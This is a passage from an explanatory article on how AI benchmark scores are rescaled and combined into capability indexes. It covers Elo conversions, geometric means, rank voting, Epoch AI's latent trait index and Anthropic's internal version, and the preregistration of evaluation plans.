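Scores scaled to human performance also depend on which humans the evaluator tests. Suppose people average 90% on the quiz that P and Q took. If the coding tasks are tried by professional programmers who score 80%, P leads by 0.59 to 0.57. If they are tried by amateurs who score 40%, Q leads by 0.80 to 0.71. In games, if the human players barely beat random play, the denominator is tiny and a modest program can look vastly superhuman.

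### Letting other systems set the range

When there are no human scores, an evaluator can take the range from the systems under test. Minimum-maximum scaling gives the lowest score on each test a zero and the highest a one:

$$s' = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}.$$

Standard-deviation scaling expresses each score as a distance from the average, in units of the typical spread:

$$z = \frac{s - \bar{s}}{\sigma}.$$

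Here $\bar{s}$ is the mean score on the test and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Both methods seem to treat the tests equally, because each test ends up with the same range or the same spread. But the range now depends on who else took the test. Add a third system, R, and its scores decide which of P and Q comes out ahead:

| R's scores | Min-max, P | Min-max, Q | Std. deviation, P | Std. deviation, Q |
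|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz 40%, coding 40% | 0.50 | 0.73 | −0.16 | 0.37 |
| Quiz 68%, coding 0% | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

P and Q have the same raw scores in both rows. In the first row, R's poor quiz score widens the quiz range to 45 points, while the coding scores span only 20, so Q's 16-point lead in coding counts for much more than P's 15-point lead on the quiz. In the second row, the quiz range is 17 points and the coding range is 36, so P's lead counts for more. A developer with several weak models could change the order of the leaders by choosing which weak model to enter.

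Scaling by the observed range or spread also cancels any chance correction made beforehand. Subtracting 25 from every quiz score and dividing by 75 changes the gaps between systems and the range by the same factor, so the results in the table would be identical.

Equal spread isn't always desirable either. Suppose three systems score 97%, 96% and 95% on an old test and 70%, 50% and 30% on a new one. Standard-deviation scaling gives them the same values on both tests, though the old one is nearly saturated and a one-point gap on it could easily be luck.

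The method is most useful when one of the inputs has an arbitrary scale, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. Epoch AI chose the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and the index has no maximum. Vyas's composite of AI rankings, published on a personal site, combines it with three other measures, including the Artificial Analysis index. Vyas shifts and stretches the Epoch values to match the mean and standard deviation of the other three measures. This keeps values around 150 from outweighing the other measures, but if a new set of models changes the spread of any component, the conversion changes for every model.

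An evaluator can also discard the sizes of the scores and keep only their order. A system's rank on a test is one plus the number of systems that beat it, and its average rank is the mean of its ranks over all the tests. P and Q each win once, so they tie at 1.5 if no other systems are present. This method works with any mixture of units, because converting minutes to hours does not change the order. It assumes that each one-place difference counts equally, whether the gap in scores is one point or fifty.

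Dehghani and colleagues describe a variant meant to keep trivial score gaps from affecting ranks. It sorts scores into buckets one percentage point wide and gives every system in a bucket the same rank. Scores of 85.1% and 85.9% then tie, but 84.9% and 85.1% still get different ranks because a bucket boundary lies between them.

### Elo ratings and task lengths

Fixing the ends of the range in advance prevents a newcomer from moving everyone else. Artificial Analysis does this for AA-Briefcase. Its conversion of an Elo rating $E$ is minimum-maximum scaling with ends set permanently at 500 and 2,500:

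$$s' = \frac{E - 500}{2{,}000}, \quad \text{limited to between 0 and 1}.$$

A model's Elo rating can change as new opponents are added. Raschka explains that Artificial Analysis freezes the rating used in a model's official total, so the rating on the model's page may later differ from the one in the index. Freezing keeps the totals stable, but a frozen rating may become a poor guide to how an old model would do against new opponents.

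The company could have chosen other endpoints for the range, and the choice can decide which model leads when scores are close. Suppose P has an Elo rating of 1,300 and Q has 1,360. The formula converts these to 40 and 43 points out of 100. Averaging these with the chance-corrected quiz scores and the coding scores gives P 46.7 and Q 46.3. If the formula divided by 1,000 instead, the converted ratings would be 80 and 86, and Q would lead by 60.7 to 60.

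Neither divisor follows from how Elo works. Treating 2,000 Elo points as equal to the full range of a coding test, from 0% to 100%, is a decision about how much the two tests should count. This choice may also give the Elo test less influence than its published weight suggests. If the leading systems all have ratings between 1,100 and 1,500, their converted scores span 20 points, while their coding scores might span 60.

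Another conversion has a clearer meaning. The Elo formula turns a difference in ratings into an expected result, so an evaluator can report each system's chance of beating a fixed opponent with rating $E_0$:

$$s' = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_0 - E)/400}}.$$

But the choice of opponent can greatly change the gap between two models' scores. When Artificial Analysis launched version 4.0 of its index in January 2026, VentureBeat reported ratings of 1,442 for GPT-5.2 and 1,403 for Claude Opus 4.5 on GDPval-AA, another test of office work. Against an opponent rated 1,400, the two models would be expected to win about 56% and 50% of their contests. Against one rated 1,000, they would be expected to win 92.7% and 91.1%. The gap shrinks from nearly six percentage points to less than two because both models would almost always beat the weaker opponent. The straight-line formula gives a gap of about two points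 in either case.

Even the starting point of an Elo scale is a convention. When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to version 4.1 in June, it also upgraded GDPval-AA and re-based that test's ratings on a human baseline. If a change like this raised every rating by 200 and the formula stayed the same, every system would gain 10 points on the test. The systems would stay in the same order unless some hit the formula's upper limit, but a reader comparing new totals with old ones would mistake the change for progress.

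Task lengths raise a different problem, which is whether to count hours or doublings. Counting hours up to a maximum of 16, a system that goes from a 1-hour horizon to a 2-hour one gains about 6 points out of 100. A system that goes from 4 hours to 8 gains 25. Taking logarithms makes the two gains equal:

$$s' = \frac{\ln(h / h_{\min})}{\ln(h_{\max} / h_{\min})}.$$

If the range runs from METR's shortest task (1 second) to its longest (16 hours), it contains nearly 16 doublings, each worth about 6.3 points out of 100. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the logarithm of the time people need for the task. That makes the logarithm a natural choice, but an employer who pays by the hour might reasonably prefer to count hours.

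### Ratios and the geometric mean

Engineers who compared computers in the 1980s often divided each machine's result by that of a reference machine, then averaged the ratios. The division removes the units, since seconds divided by seconds is a plain number. But the choice of reference machine can make either of two equally good machines look better.

Suppose system S writes 20 reports or 10 programs in an hour, while T writes 10 reports or 20 programs. Dividing S's scores by T's gives ratios of 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so S appears 25% better. Dividing T's scores by S's gives 0.5 and 2, which have the same average, so T appears 25% better.

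The quiz and coding scores of P and Q show a milder version of this effect. Relative to P, Q scores 0.82 on the quiz and 1.8 on coding, averaging 1.31. Relative to Q, P averages 0.885. Q leads in both calculations, by 31% in the first but only 13% in the second.

Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that engineers should use the geometric mean to summarise such ratios. Instead of adding $n$ numbers and dividing by $n$, it multiplies them and takes the $n$th root. S and T both get $\sqrt{2 \times 0.5} = 1$, whichever is the reference. This works for any pair of systems, because when the evaluator compares A with B, the reference scores $r_i$ cancel:

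$$\frac{\left(\prod_i a_i / r_i\right)^{1/n}}{\left(\prod_i b_i / r_i\right)^{1/n}} = \left(\prod_i \frac{a_i}{b_i}\right)^{1/n}.$$

Units also cancel when geometric means are compared, so it doesn't matter whether time horizons are in minutes or days, which is useful for a battery with mixed scores. But the geometric mean requires scores with a true zero, because it depends on the ratios between them. Adding 1,000 to every Elo rating would change those ratios, and correcting quiz scores for chance changes their ratios too.

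The geometric mean also strongly favors balanced scores. On the chance-corrected scores, P's geometric mean is 40 and Q's is 46.5, though P led on the ordinary average. Q leads here because the geometric mean depends on the ratios between scores, and Q's coding score is 80% higher than P's, while P's quiz score is only a third higher than Q's.

Dehghani and colleagues suggest using the geometric mean to deal with limited headroom. Systems can't pull far ahead on a test where scores are close to the maximum, so an ordinary average gives more influence to tests with room left. For percentages, however, the geometric mean seems to make this imbalance worse. If P improved from 20% to 30% on coding, its geometric mean over the two tests would rise by 22%, while an improvement from 85% to 95% on the quiz would raise it by less than 6%.

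Smith (1988) made a more basic objection in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, arguing that the time a computer takes to finish its work is the ultimate measure of its performance. He used an example from Fleming and Wallace's paper, published two years earlier, in which the first of two programs makes up 60% of the workload. One processor needs 10 seconds for the first program and 80 for the second, and another needs 40 and 20. Their weighted average times are 38 and 32 seconds, so the second processor is faster for this workload. The weighted geometric means are 23.0 and 30.3, which put the first ahead. Smith called the geometric mean consistent but "consistently wrong". He advised adding up the times before dividing by a reference machine's total.

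Smith is right when the results share a unit that matters, as running times do. AI tests seldom share such a unit, but an evaluator could try to supply one. Suppose each correct quiz answer saves somebody a minute and each finished coding task saves an hour. With 100 items on each test, P would save about 21 hours and Q about 37. These totals are more informative than either average, provided the estimates of time saved are sound and wrong answers do no harm. Without such estimates, the geometric mean at least stops the choice of reference system from affecting the result.

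Multiplying scores together works worst when a system scores zero on any test, because the whole product becomes zero. A system with 100% on the quiz and 0% on coding would rank below one with 1% on both. Zeros are common on hard tests, and correcting for chance can produce negative scores, for which the method has no sensible meaning.

Some evaluators might add a small constant to every score to avoid this, but then the ranking depends on the size of the constant. The quiz specialist wins by about 10 to 2 if the evaluator adds one percentage point, but loses by 0.3 to 1 if the evaluator adds a thousandth of a point.

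### Ten points on two tests

Putting two tests on the same range doesn't make a ten-point gain represent the same improvement on both, even if the range has sensible ends and there are no zeros. If one test's tasks are nearly equal in difficulty, a small improvement in a system may let it solve most of them. On a test whose tasks run from trivial to almost impossible, the same improvement may let it solve only a few more.

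Ho and colleagues allow for this by fitting an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, with a slope that depends on how widely the difficulty of its tasks varies. Suppose a system scores 50% on two tests, one with a slope of 1 and the other with a slope of 3. If its estimated ability rises by half a unit, its score rises 12 points to 62% on the first test and 32 points to 82% on the second, even though both tests run from 0 to 100.

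A ten-point gain can also represent different amounts of added ability within one test. On the curve that Ho and colleagues use, going from 85% to 95% takes about three times as much added ability as going from 50% to 60%. They chose the curve's shape mainly for simplicity, and a different curve could fit the scores about as well and give a different ratio.

Epoch AI intends its index to be linear, so that going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. But it warns that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. A gain of 10 points would therefore roughly quadruple the time horizon, adding 3 hours for a system that starts at 1 hour and 12 hours for one that starts at 4.

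An evaluator can't tell from the percentages, even after rescaling them, whether the gap of 15 raw points between P and Q on the quiz represents a larger difference in ability than the gap of 16 on coding. Answering this would take evidence from outside the two tests, such as how much each gap changes what the systems can do in real work.

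## Combining the rescaled scores into one index

Once the scores share a range, evaluators can combine them in three main ways. They can take a weighted mean, add up each system's ranks on the individual tests, or fit a latent trait model, a statistical model that infers one unobserved ability from all the scores. The methods differ mainly in how they set each test's weight and how they handle missing scores.

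### The weighted mean

A weighted mean is the easiest index to read, and anyone with the table of scores can recalculate it. The weights also show the evaluator's priorities. For example, Artificial Analysis gives 10% of its index to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to not making up answers on it. A hospital that cares more about invented answers could swap the two weights and recalculate every total.

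The drawback is that every system needs a score on every test. Suppose one system scores 80, 60 and 10 on three tests, for a mean of 50. A second system scores 75 and 55 on the first two and has no score on the third. Its mean is 65, even though it scored lower on both tests they share. The evaluator has to run the missing test, guess the result or leave the second system out.

An evaluator who collects other people's results is missing most of the scores. For the first version of Epoch AI's index, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

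Artificial Analysis avoids this by running the tests itself, but whenever it changes the list of tests, it has to test the old models again or drop them. Globaia, a science communication group, used the Intelligence Index for a chart of progress since 2023. It switched to Epoch AI's index in November 2026 because Artificial Analysis had re-scored only the newest models for version 5 of the Intelligence Index.

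### Tasks as voters

Rank-based methods discard the units of the scores. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) treat these methods as elections in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Each task yields a ranking of the models, and a rule combines these rankings into one. They call a benchmark that combines rankings ordinal and one that averages scores cardinal.

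A common ordinal rule counts how often a model beats another model on a task. With no ties or gaps in the data, this gives the same order as the average rank. HELM, a large collection of language model tests from Stanford, works this way. Zhang and Hardt show what can go wrong with an example of nine tasks and three models, to which they then add a fourth, D:

| Number of tasks | Order, best first | Order once D enters |
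|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first, A and B have 10 wins each and C has 7. After D enters, B has 19 and A has 16. (The paper's figure of 17 for A is a slip that doesn't affect the result.) The order of A, B and C on each task hasn't changed, but B now leads A because it beats D on all nine tasks, while A beats D on only six.

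The results for the original three models already form a cycle, since A beats B on six of the nine tasks, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five. Any ranking of the three will therefore place at least one model above another that beats it on most of the tasks.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no voting rule escapes problems of this kind, and Zhang and Hardt restate his theorem for benchmarks. Given at least three tasks and three models, no ordinal rule can meet all of these conditions:

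- No single task dictates the final order.
- If every task puts X above Y, so does the final order.
- The final order of X and Y depends only on how the tasks order those two.
- The rule works for every possible set of rankings.

Counting wins violates the third condition, as adding D shows. A weighted mean satisfies it if the evaluator fixed the ranges in advance, because adding a system then doesn't change the other systems' averages. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a weighted mean, which uses the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their order. But Zhang and Hardt point out that a test with a very wide spread of scores can come close to determining the mean by itself.

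#### Diversity against stability

The theorem says that trouble is possible for any ordinal rule, not that it is common. Zhang and Hardt therefore measured how often real benchmarks run into it. They first needed a number for how much the tasks disagree. With $n$ tasks and $m$ models, let $\Sigma$ be the sum of squared differences between each model's total of ranks and the average total. Diversity is then

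$$W = 1 - \frac{12\,\Sigma}{n^2(m^3 - m)}.$$

It is 0 when all tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 when the rankings look random. For the nine tasks in the example, it is 0.96 before D is added.

For cardinal benchmarks, they measured stability by replacing part of each test's answer key with random answers. This shouldn't change which model is better at the test, but it shrinks the gaps between models, which has the same effect as giving the test less weight. They then searched for the mix of random answers that changed the final ranking most.

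Across seven cardinal benchmarks and some artificial ones, more diverse benchmarks were less stable, with a correlation of 0.96. SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tests, had a diversity of 0.13, and the worst mix reversed the order of 12% of model pairs. The worst mix reversed 54% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had a diversity of 0.82 and whose six tests ranged from common sense to mathematics.

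These are worst cases, because the search could randomise up to 99% of a test's answers, which few people would call a trivial change. The results are less dramatic when at least half of every answer key stays intact, so that no test can lose more than half its influence. Two reasonable people could easily choose weights that differ by that much, a factor of two. Even with this limit, the search could reverse 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard and move one model by 45% of the length of the list.

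The result for ordinal benchmarks is weaker. The researchers ranked the top fifth of the models and looked for weaker models that would change the ranking if added. Diversity and instability had a correlation of 0.61 across 11 benchmarks and the artificial ones. In more than half of the 11, some model moved by at least half the length of the list. However, seven of the benchmarks had only 26 models each, so the top fifth was about five models and half the list was only two places.

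Diverse tasks are still worth including. A battery made of copies of one test would rank models the same way under any weights, but it would measure only what that test measures. When tests rank models differently, the overall order must depend on how much each test counts, and switching from scores to ranks only makes that choice of weights less visible.

### A model of how scores arise

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a latent trait model, so it starts from an assumption about where scores come from. Each model has one capability, $C$. Each benchmark has a difficulty, $D$, and a slope, $\alpha$, which describes how sharply scores rise as capability increases. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score is

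$$\mu = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles with hidden rules. Both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
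| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI is better than WeirdML at separating two models near 145. But a model at 165 has an expected score of about 98% on ARC-AGI, so the test can hardly separate it from a stronger model. The same model's expected score on WeirdML is 83%, so WeirdML can still separate the two.

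Nobody knows $C$, $D$ or $\alpha$ beforehand, so they have to be estimated from the scores. In the original paper, Ho and colleagues chose the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian fit, which starts from a wide range of possible values and keeps those that are plausible given the scores. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch switched to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. For example, an analyst can now calculate the share of plausible fits in which one model beats another.

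The published index value is the average over those fits, with an interval that contains the middle 90% of them. The fit starts by assuming only that capabilities and difficulties fall within a very wide range, and it doesn't use release dates or computing power. It also estimates how much slopes typically vary, which keeps a benchmark with only a few scores from getting an extreme slope by chance.

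Epoch AI requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90% after the correction for guessing, because scores near the ends of the scale give little information about capability. If a model meets this requirement, Epoch AI also keeps its scores outside that range.

#### Where 130 and 150 come from

The scores alone don't determine the numbers on the scale. As with Elo ratings, adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty wouldn't change any prediction. Neither would doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes. To settle on one scale, Epoch AI has to set the values of two points arbitrarily.

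Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. The live index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Because these two scores are fixed, they have no margin of error, and every other model's margin of error applies to its position relative to them. Epoch AI says it may revisit these reference points as new models and benchmarks arrive.

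### Weights that nobody chose

Epoch AI doesn't assign weights to its benchmarks, but the fit in effect gives more weight to those with steeper slopes. Near the middle of the range, one extra point of capability raises the expected score by a quarter of the slope, which is 2 percentage points on WeirdML and about 5 on ARC-AGI. If scores on both tests are typically off by 5 percentage points, a WeirdML score gives a model's capability to within about 2.5 points, and an ARC-AGI score to within about 1.

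The best way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by one over the square of its error. With equal noise, ARC-AGI therefore counts $(0.21/0.08)^2 \approx 6.9$ times as much as WeirdML. More generally, the information that a score gives about capability is roughly

$$I \approx \frac{\alpha^2\,\mu(1-\mu)}{4\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the expected score and $\sigma$ is the benchmark's noise at the middle of its range. Epoch AI estimates $\sigma$ separately for each benchmark.

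Suppose one model scores 60% on WeirdML and 40% on ARC-AGI, and another does the reverse. Both average 50%, but on these two tests alone, the first would get an index score of about 144.4 and the second about 146.4.

If every system took every test, this method would be close to a weighted mean with weights derived from the data. Each percentage point on ARC-AGI would count about 2.6 times as much as one on WeirdML. The figure of seven is larger because it compares whole estimates of capability, and a point of capability also corresponds to 2.6 times as many percentage points on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML.

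The calculation doesn't account for whether grid puzzles matter more than machine learning problems. Slopes are steepest when a benchmark's tasks are similar in difficulty, so a benchmark builder could gain more influence over the scores of models near that level by leaving out the easiest and hardest tasks.

#### Tests that disagree with the rest

The noise term also affects the weights. If models' scores on a benchmark bear little relation to how they do elsewhere, the fit can give that benchmark a shallow slope, a large $\sigma$ or both, and each reduces its weight. Doubling $\sigma$ for ARC-AGI would cut its weight to a quarter, from 6.9 times that of WeirdML to 1.7 times.

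This is useful if the odd benchmark is badly made, because its scores get little weight even if nobody has found the fault. But the odd benchmark may be the only good test of something important, and it would get little weight in that case too. With 30 text benchmarks and one test of listening to music, the index would mostly measure whatever the 30 have in common, and differences in musical ability would count as noise.

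Near-duplicate benchmarks make this worse. The fit treats each benchmark's deviation from the curve as independent random error, so five very similar coding tests count as five separate pieces of evidence and shift the common scale towards coding. Someone who sets weights by hand can notice the overlap and give the five tests the combined weight of one.

Specialised models get lower values for the same reason. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its own field. For example, a model that scores 90% on WeirdML and only 20% on ARC-AGI would get about 173 from its WeirdML score alone, but about 143 from the two scores together.

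Ho and colleagues found milder versions of this when they compared actual scores with predicted ones. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and often worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Whether a single number can describe such models has to be checked against the data. Epoch AI gives readers some of the detail by also publishing separate values for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale, so a model might have 160 for mathematics and 155 overall.

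### Systems that share no tests

*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* advertises that the index can compare models never tested on the same benchmarks. The index links them through other models.

Suppose an old model scores 50% on an old test, and a newer one scores 73%. If the test has a slope of 0.1, the newer model is 10 points ahead on the index. On a hard new test with the same slope, the newer model scores 50% and the latest model scores 73%. The latest model is therefore 10 points ahead of the newer one and 20 ahead of the old one, though the old and latest models have no test in common.

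Errors build up along the chain. If each 10-point step is uncertain by 3 points and the errors are independent, the total over two steps is uncertain by about 4 points, and over four steps by 6. A fault in the middle can also distort the comparison between the ends. If a different company from the latest model's developer had trained the linking model on questions from the new test, the linking model might have scored 73% instead of 50%. The latest model would then appear no better than the linking model, and its estimated lead over the old model would fall from 20 points to 10.

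In practice, most models are linked by several routes, so a single bad score has less effect. The links are weakest at the top of the scale, where new tests have few scores, most of them near zero. Ho and colleagues thought their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

#### Anthropic's private version

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method to track its own models. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes the resulting index, called the Anthropic ECI (AECI). The index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

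Anthropic fits the public and private scores together so that they share one scale. But only a few models and benchmarks appear in both sets, so the link between them is weak, and the company warns that its numbers aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. The private tests also change what the scale measures. If they emphasize research and coding, as would be natural for the company that chose them, the common factor will too. So if a model scores 155 on one index and 158 on the other, the difference may not reflect any change in its abilities.

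Most of the benchmarks had a difficulty below Claude Mythos Preview's ability, so the model's value on the index was uncertain even with hundreds of tests. To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This shows how much the index changes when tests are dropped from the company's list, but not how much it would change if the list included tests the company never wrote. Anthropic itself names the selection of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

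The company wanted the index mainly to see whether its progress was accelerating. It fitted one straight line to the scores of its leading models before a chosen date and another to the scores of those after it, then divided the second slope by the first. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three dates it used. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post about the model, quotes a later comparison from Anthropic in which Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above a trend based on only eight models. That trend had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so the lead was roughly five months.

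#### The Progress Index

Artificial Analysis now publishes both kinds of index. On October 27, 2026, it launched the Progress Index v1, alongside version 5 of its weighted mean, to track capability over time on one continuous scale. On its *AI Trends* page, the company describes the new index as an estimate of general capability from item response theory, another name for latent trait modelling, across its own evaluations. The company says the index is meant to compare models released years apart.

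It makes sense to use the weighted mean to compare today's models and a latent trait model for charts that run over several years. With the weighted mean, a customer choosing between models can see exactly which tests made the difference, but scores stop being comparable over time whenever the company replaces its tests. A latent trait model can connect the old and new lists of tests through the AI models that took both. Because the company runs the evaluations itself, it can also choose old models to retest and so strengthen weak links between the lists, which is often impossible for an index built on other people's results.

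The trends page shows only the highest-scoring effort setting of each model, so its line doesn't track progress at a fixed cost.

### What a point is worth

A ten-point gain on one test may represent a larger improvement than a ten-point gain on another. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, argues that latent trait models, which are meant to fix this, can't do so because the statistician's choice of curve determines the size of a point, and other curves can fit the scores about as well.

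We can relabel the capabilities in any fit with any rule that keeps them in the same order, so that models at 130, 140 and 150 become, say, 130, 132 and 150. If we then redraw each benchmark's curve to match, every predicted score stays exactly the same, so both versions fit the data equally well. The original is special only because its curves all have the standard S shape. If we don't assume that every benchmark follows that shape, we can infer the order of the models from the data, but not the sizes of the gaps between them.

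According to the essay, using a different reasonable curve would not change the broad picture very much. Its larger concern is the choice of benchmarks. People write new tests to separate the models available at the time, and benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. Many of them also test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which the new reasoning models were good at. If the tests shifted towards the newest models' strengths, those models would move further ahead on the index even if general progress was steady.

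Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the speed-up starting in April 2024. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration later that year. The essay suggests that both could reflect the same change in the tests, because METR also joined a set of short tasks to a set of longer ones. The essay calls the evidence for this far from conclusive, and a real acceleration from reasoning models would look much the same.

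*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives firmer evidence that gaps between models are more fragile than rankings. Zhu used a latent trait model to adjust AI prices for quality and found that the adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half. When Zhu left out the benchmarks flagged for contamination, the ranking of the models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new versions. But the distances between the models changed enough to move the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of the original decline.

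#### Epoch AI's answer

Epoch AI agrees with part of the objection, saying that absolute values on its index are meaningless by themselves and that the index is meant only for comparing models. Ho and colleagues suggest using familiar models as reference points. On their scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65, so o1-mini was about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Shifting or stretching the whole scale would not change that relative position.

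It doesn't stay true if someone stretches some parts of the scale more than others, which is what the essay is about. Epoch AI also says that a change in the index's slope indicates faster or slower progress. That requires comparing gaps at different points on the scale, and only the assumed curve makes those gaps comparable. Anthropic's slope ratios depend on the assumed curve too. A claim that one model is ahead of another is much safer, at least when their intervals don't overlap.

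Globaia reports that the index rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and concludes that AI capability is accelerating faster than any earlier general-purpose technology. The index can't support that conclusion because earlier technologies, such as electricity, have no comparable score.

Epoch AI could reply that the index does predict things outside itself. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from their capability estimates to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both, and checked it on the rest. The estimates explained 85% of the variation in the horizons, while the 18 single benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%.

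But this good fit doesn't show which of the two scales is right. Equal steps on the index multiply the time horizon, so the same models improve steadily when measured by the index and at an accelerating rate when measured by time horizon.

A safer way to use the index is to convert a gap between index scores back into predicted test scores, as Epoch AI's website does with a curve for each benchmark. In its example, a rise from 140 to 150 on the index corresponds to a predicted rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. These predictions have units, and anyone can check them by running the tests.

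## Registering the test before the results exist

An evaluator who can see scores while choosing tasks, scales or weights can bias a ranking without meaning to. Registering the plan first prevents this only for the choices the plan covers. If the plan names the tasks but not how scores will be rescaled, the evaluator can still settle on a scale that puts a favoured system ahead.

### What the plan has to fix

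*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, gives a fairly complete list of what to settle before a run. The list includes the task, the model, its tools and budget, the baseline, the rules for a valid result, when to stop, and the statistical analysis. A capability battery also needs a construct, a rescaling rule and weights. The example below is for an imaginary battery that compares two developers' next models.

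| Item | Registered text |
|---|---|
| Construct | Skill at the computer-based work that people in the United States do for pay |
| Tasks | 300 tasks from a private pool of 2,000, drawn at random in proportion to employment in 20 occupational groups. A named lottery, held after both models are out, supplies the random seed |
| Eligible systems | The first general-purpose model that each developer releases after the registration date, ignoring any labelled "mini" or "lite" |
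| Prompts | One attached text for both systems, with no worked examples |
| Tools and effort | The attached agent software, no web access, the highest effort setting, at most $5 per attempt, three attempts per task |
| Scoring | The attached program passes or fails each attempt. A task's score is the share of attempts that pass. Running out of time or money is a fail |
| Rescaling | None, because guessing cannot pass a task and all scores run from 0 to 1 |
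| Weights | Every task counts equally, since the draw already reflects employment |
| Exclusions | If two reviewers who have seen no scores agree that a task is faulty, the evaluator drops it for both systems. After a server failure, the evaluator resends the identical request |
| Claim | A's model is more than 2 points better than B's. A 95% interval entirely above 2 supports this, and one entirely below 2 counts against it. Anything else is undecided |
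| Departures | A dated public log gives each change, the reason, and which scores the evaluator had seen. The final report gives the result with and without the change |

The lottery stops the evaluator from trying random seeds until one produces a convenient list of tasks. The evaluator has to log which scores they had seen before making a change, because a change made without seeing the scores is much less suspicious than one made after seeing them.

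The 2-point margin follows a rule in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, under which an improvement counts only if the low end of its confidence interval reaches the smallest gain worth having. Writing the margin down also shows whether the battery is big enough. Suppose that the difference between the two models' scores on a single task has a standard deviation of 40 points. The interval then extends

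$$1.96 \times \frac{40}{\sqrt{300}} \approx 4.5$$

points either side of the observed difference, so A would need to lead by about 6.5 points. If the evaluator expects a lead of 3 points, confirming it would take about 6,100 tasks. It's better to learn that before paying for the run.

The specimen allows an undecided result. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a registered audit of how evaluation rules affect rankings, goes further and recommends that evaluators declare ties and accept several winners instead of forcing a ranking.

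The first draft of a registration will probably have gaps. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage caused by AI agents, found five when reviewing the first version of its registration, including the lack of a minimum number of cases for calculating a rate. The study also named a replacement model in advance, in case one of the chosen models proved unusable.

Another gap is that a developer can change the model behind a name. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the software checks the model's identifier after every request and aborts if it differs from the registered one.

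### The stages of PREP-Eval

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, make registration one step in a process with six phases:

1. State the purpose of the evaluation, what would make it a success, and the resources and risks.
2. Survey the available methods, choose among them and specify the analysis.
3. Write a project plan and submit everything so far to a repository that records the date.
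4. Set up the tests, try them out, then collect and clean the data.
5. Explore the data, run the planned analysis and check its assumptions.
6. Draw conclusions, review the process and file a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

The second phase matters most for the choice of tasks. Carro and colleagues ask evaluators to justify each method without "relying solely on popularity or precedent". They complain that, in recent system cards, the largest developers justify their benchmarks mainly by popularity and don't say whether they ran others and left them out.

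They hope registration will expose that kind of selective reporting, make teams plan properly, leave a trail that outsiders can follow, and attract criticism while there is still time to use it. Early criticism also makes it harder to register a secretly finished study as new, because a reviewer may ask for changes to the design.

Carro and colleagues put pilot tests in the fourth phase, after registration, so any problem in a pilot leads to a departure from the registered plan. An evaluator could avoid many of these departures by piloting the battery on older models before registering it.

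The protocol is also quite lenient. Evaluators may keep a registration private, and they may depart from the plan, so the protocol's effectiveness depends heavily on whether anybody reads their explanations for doing so. Carro and colleagues leave open who should receive and manage the registrations. Five of their six worked examples apply the protocol to existing studies, and the sixth is hypothetical. None is a broad capability battery, and they don't show whether registering changed anyone's results.

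### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

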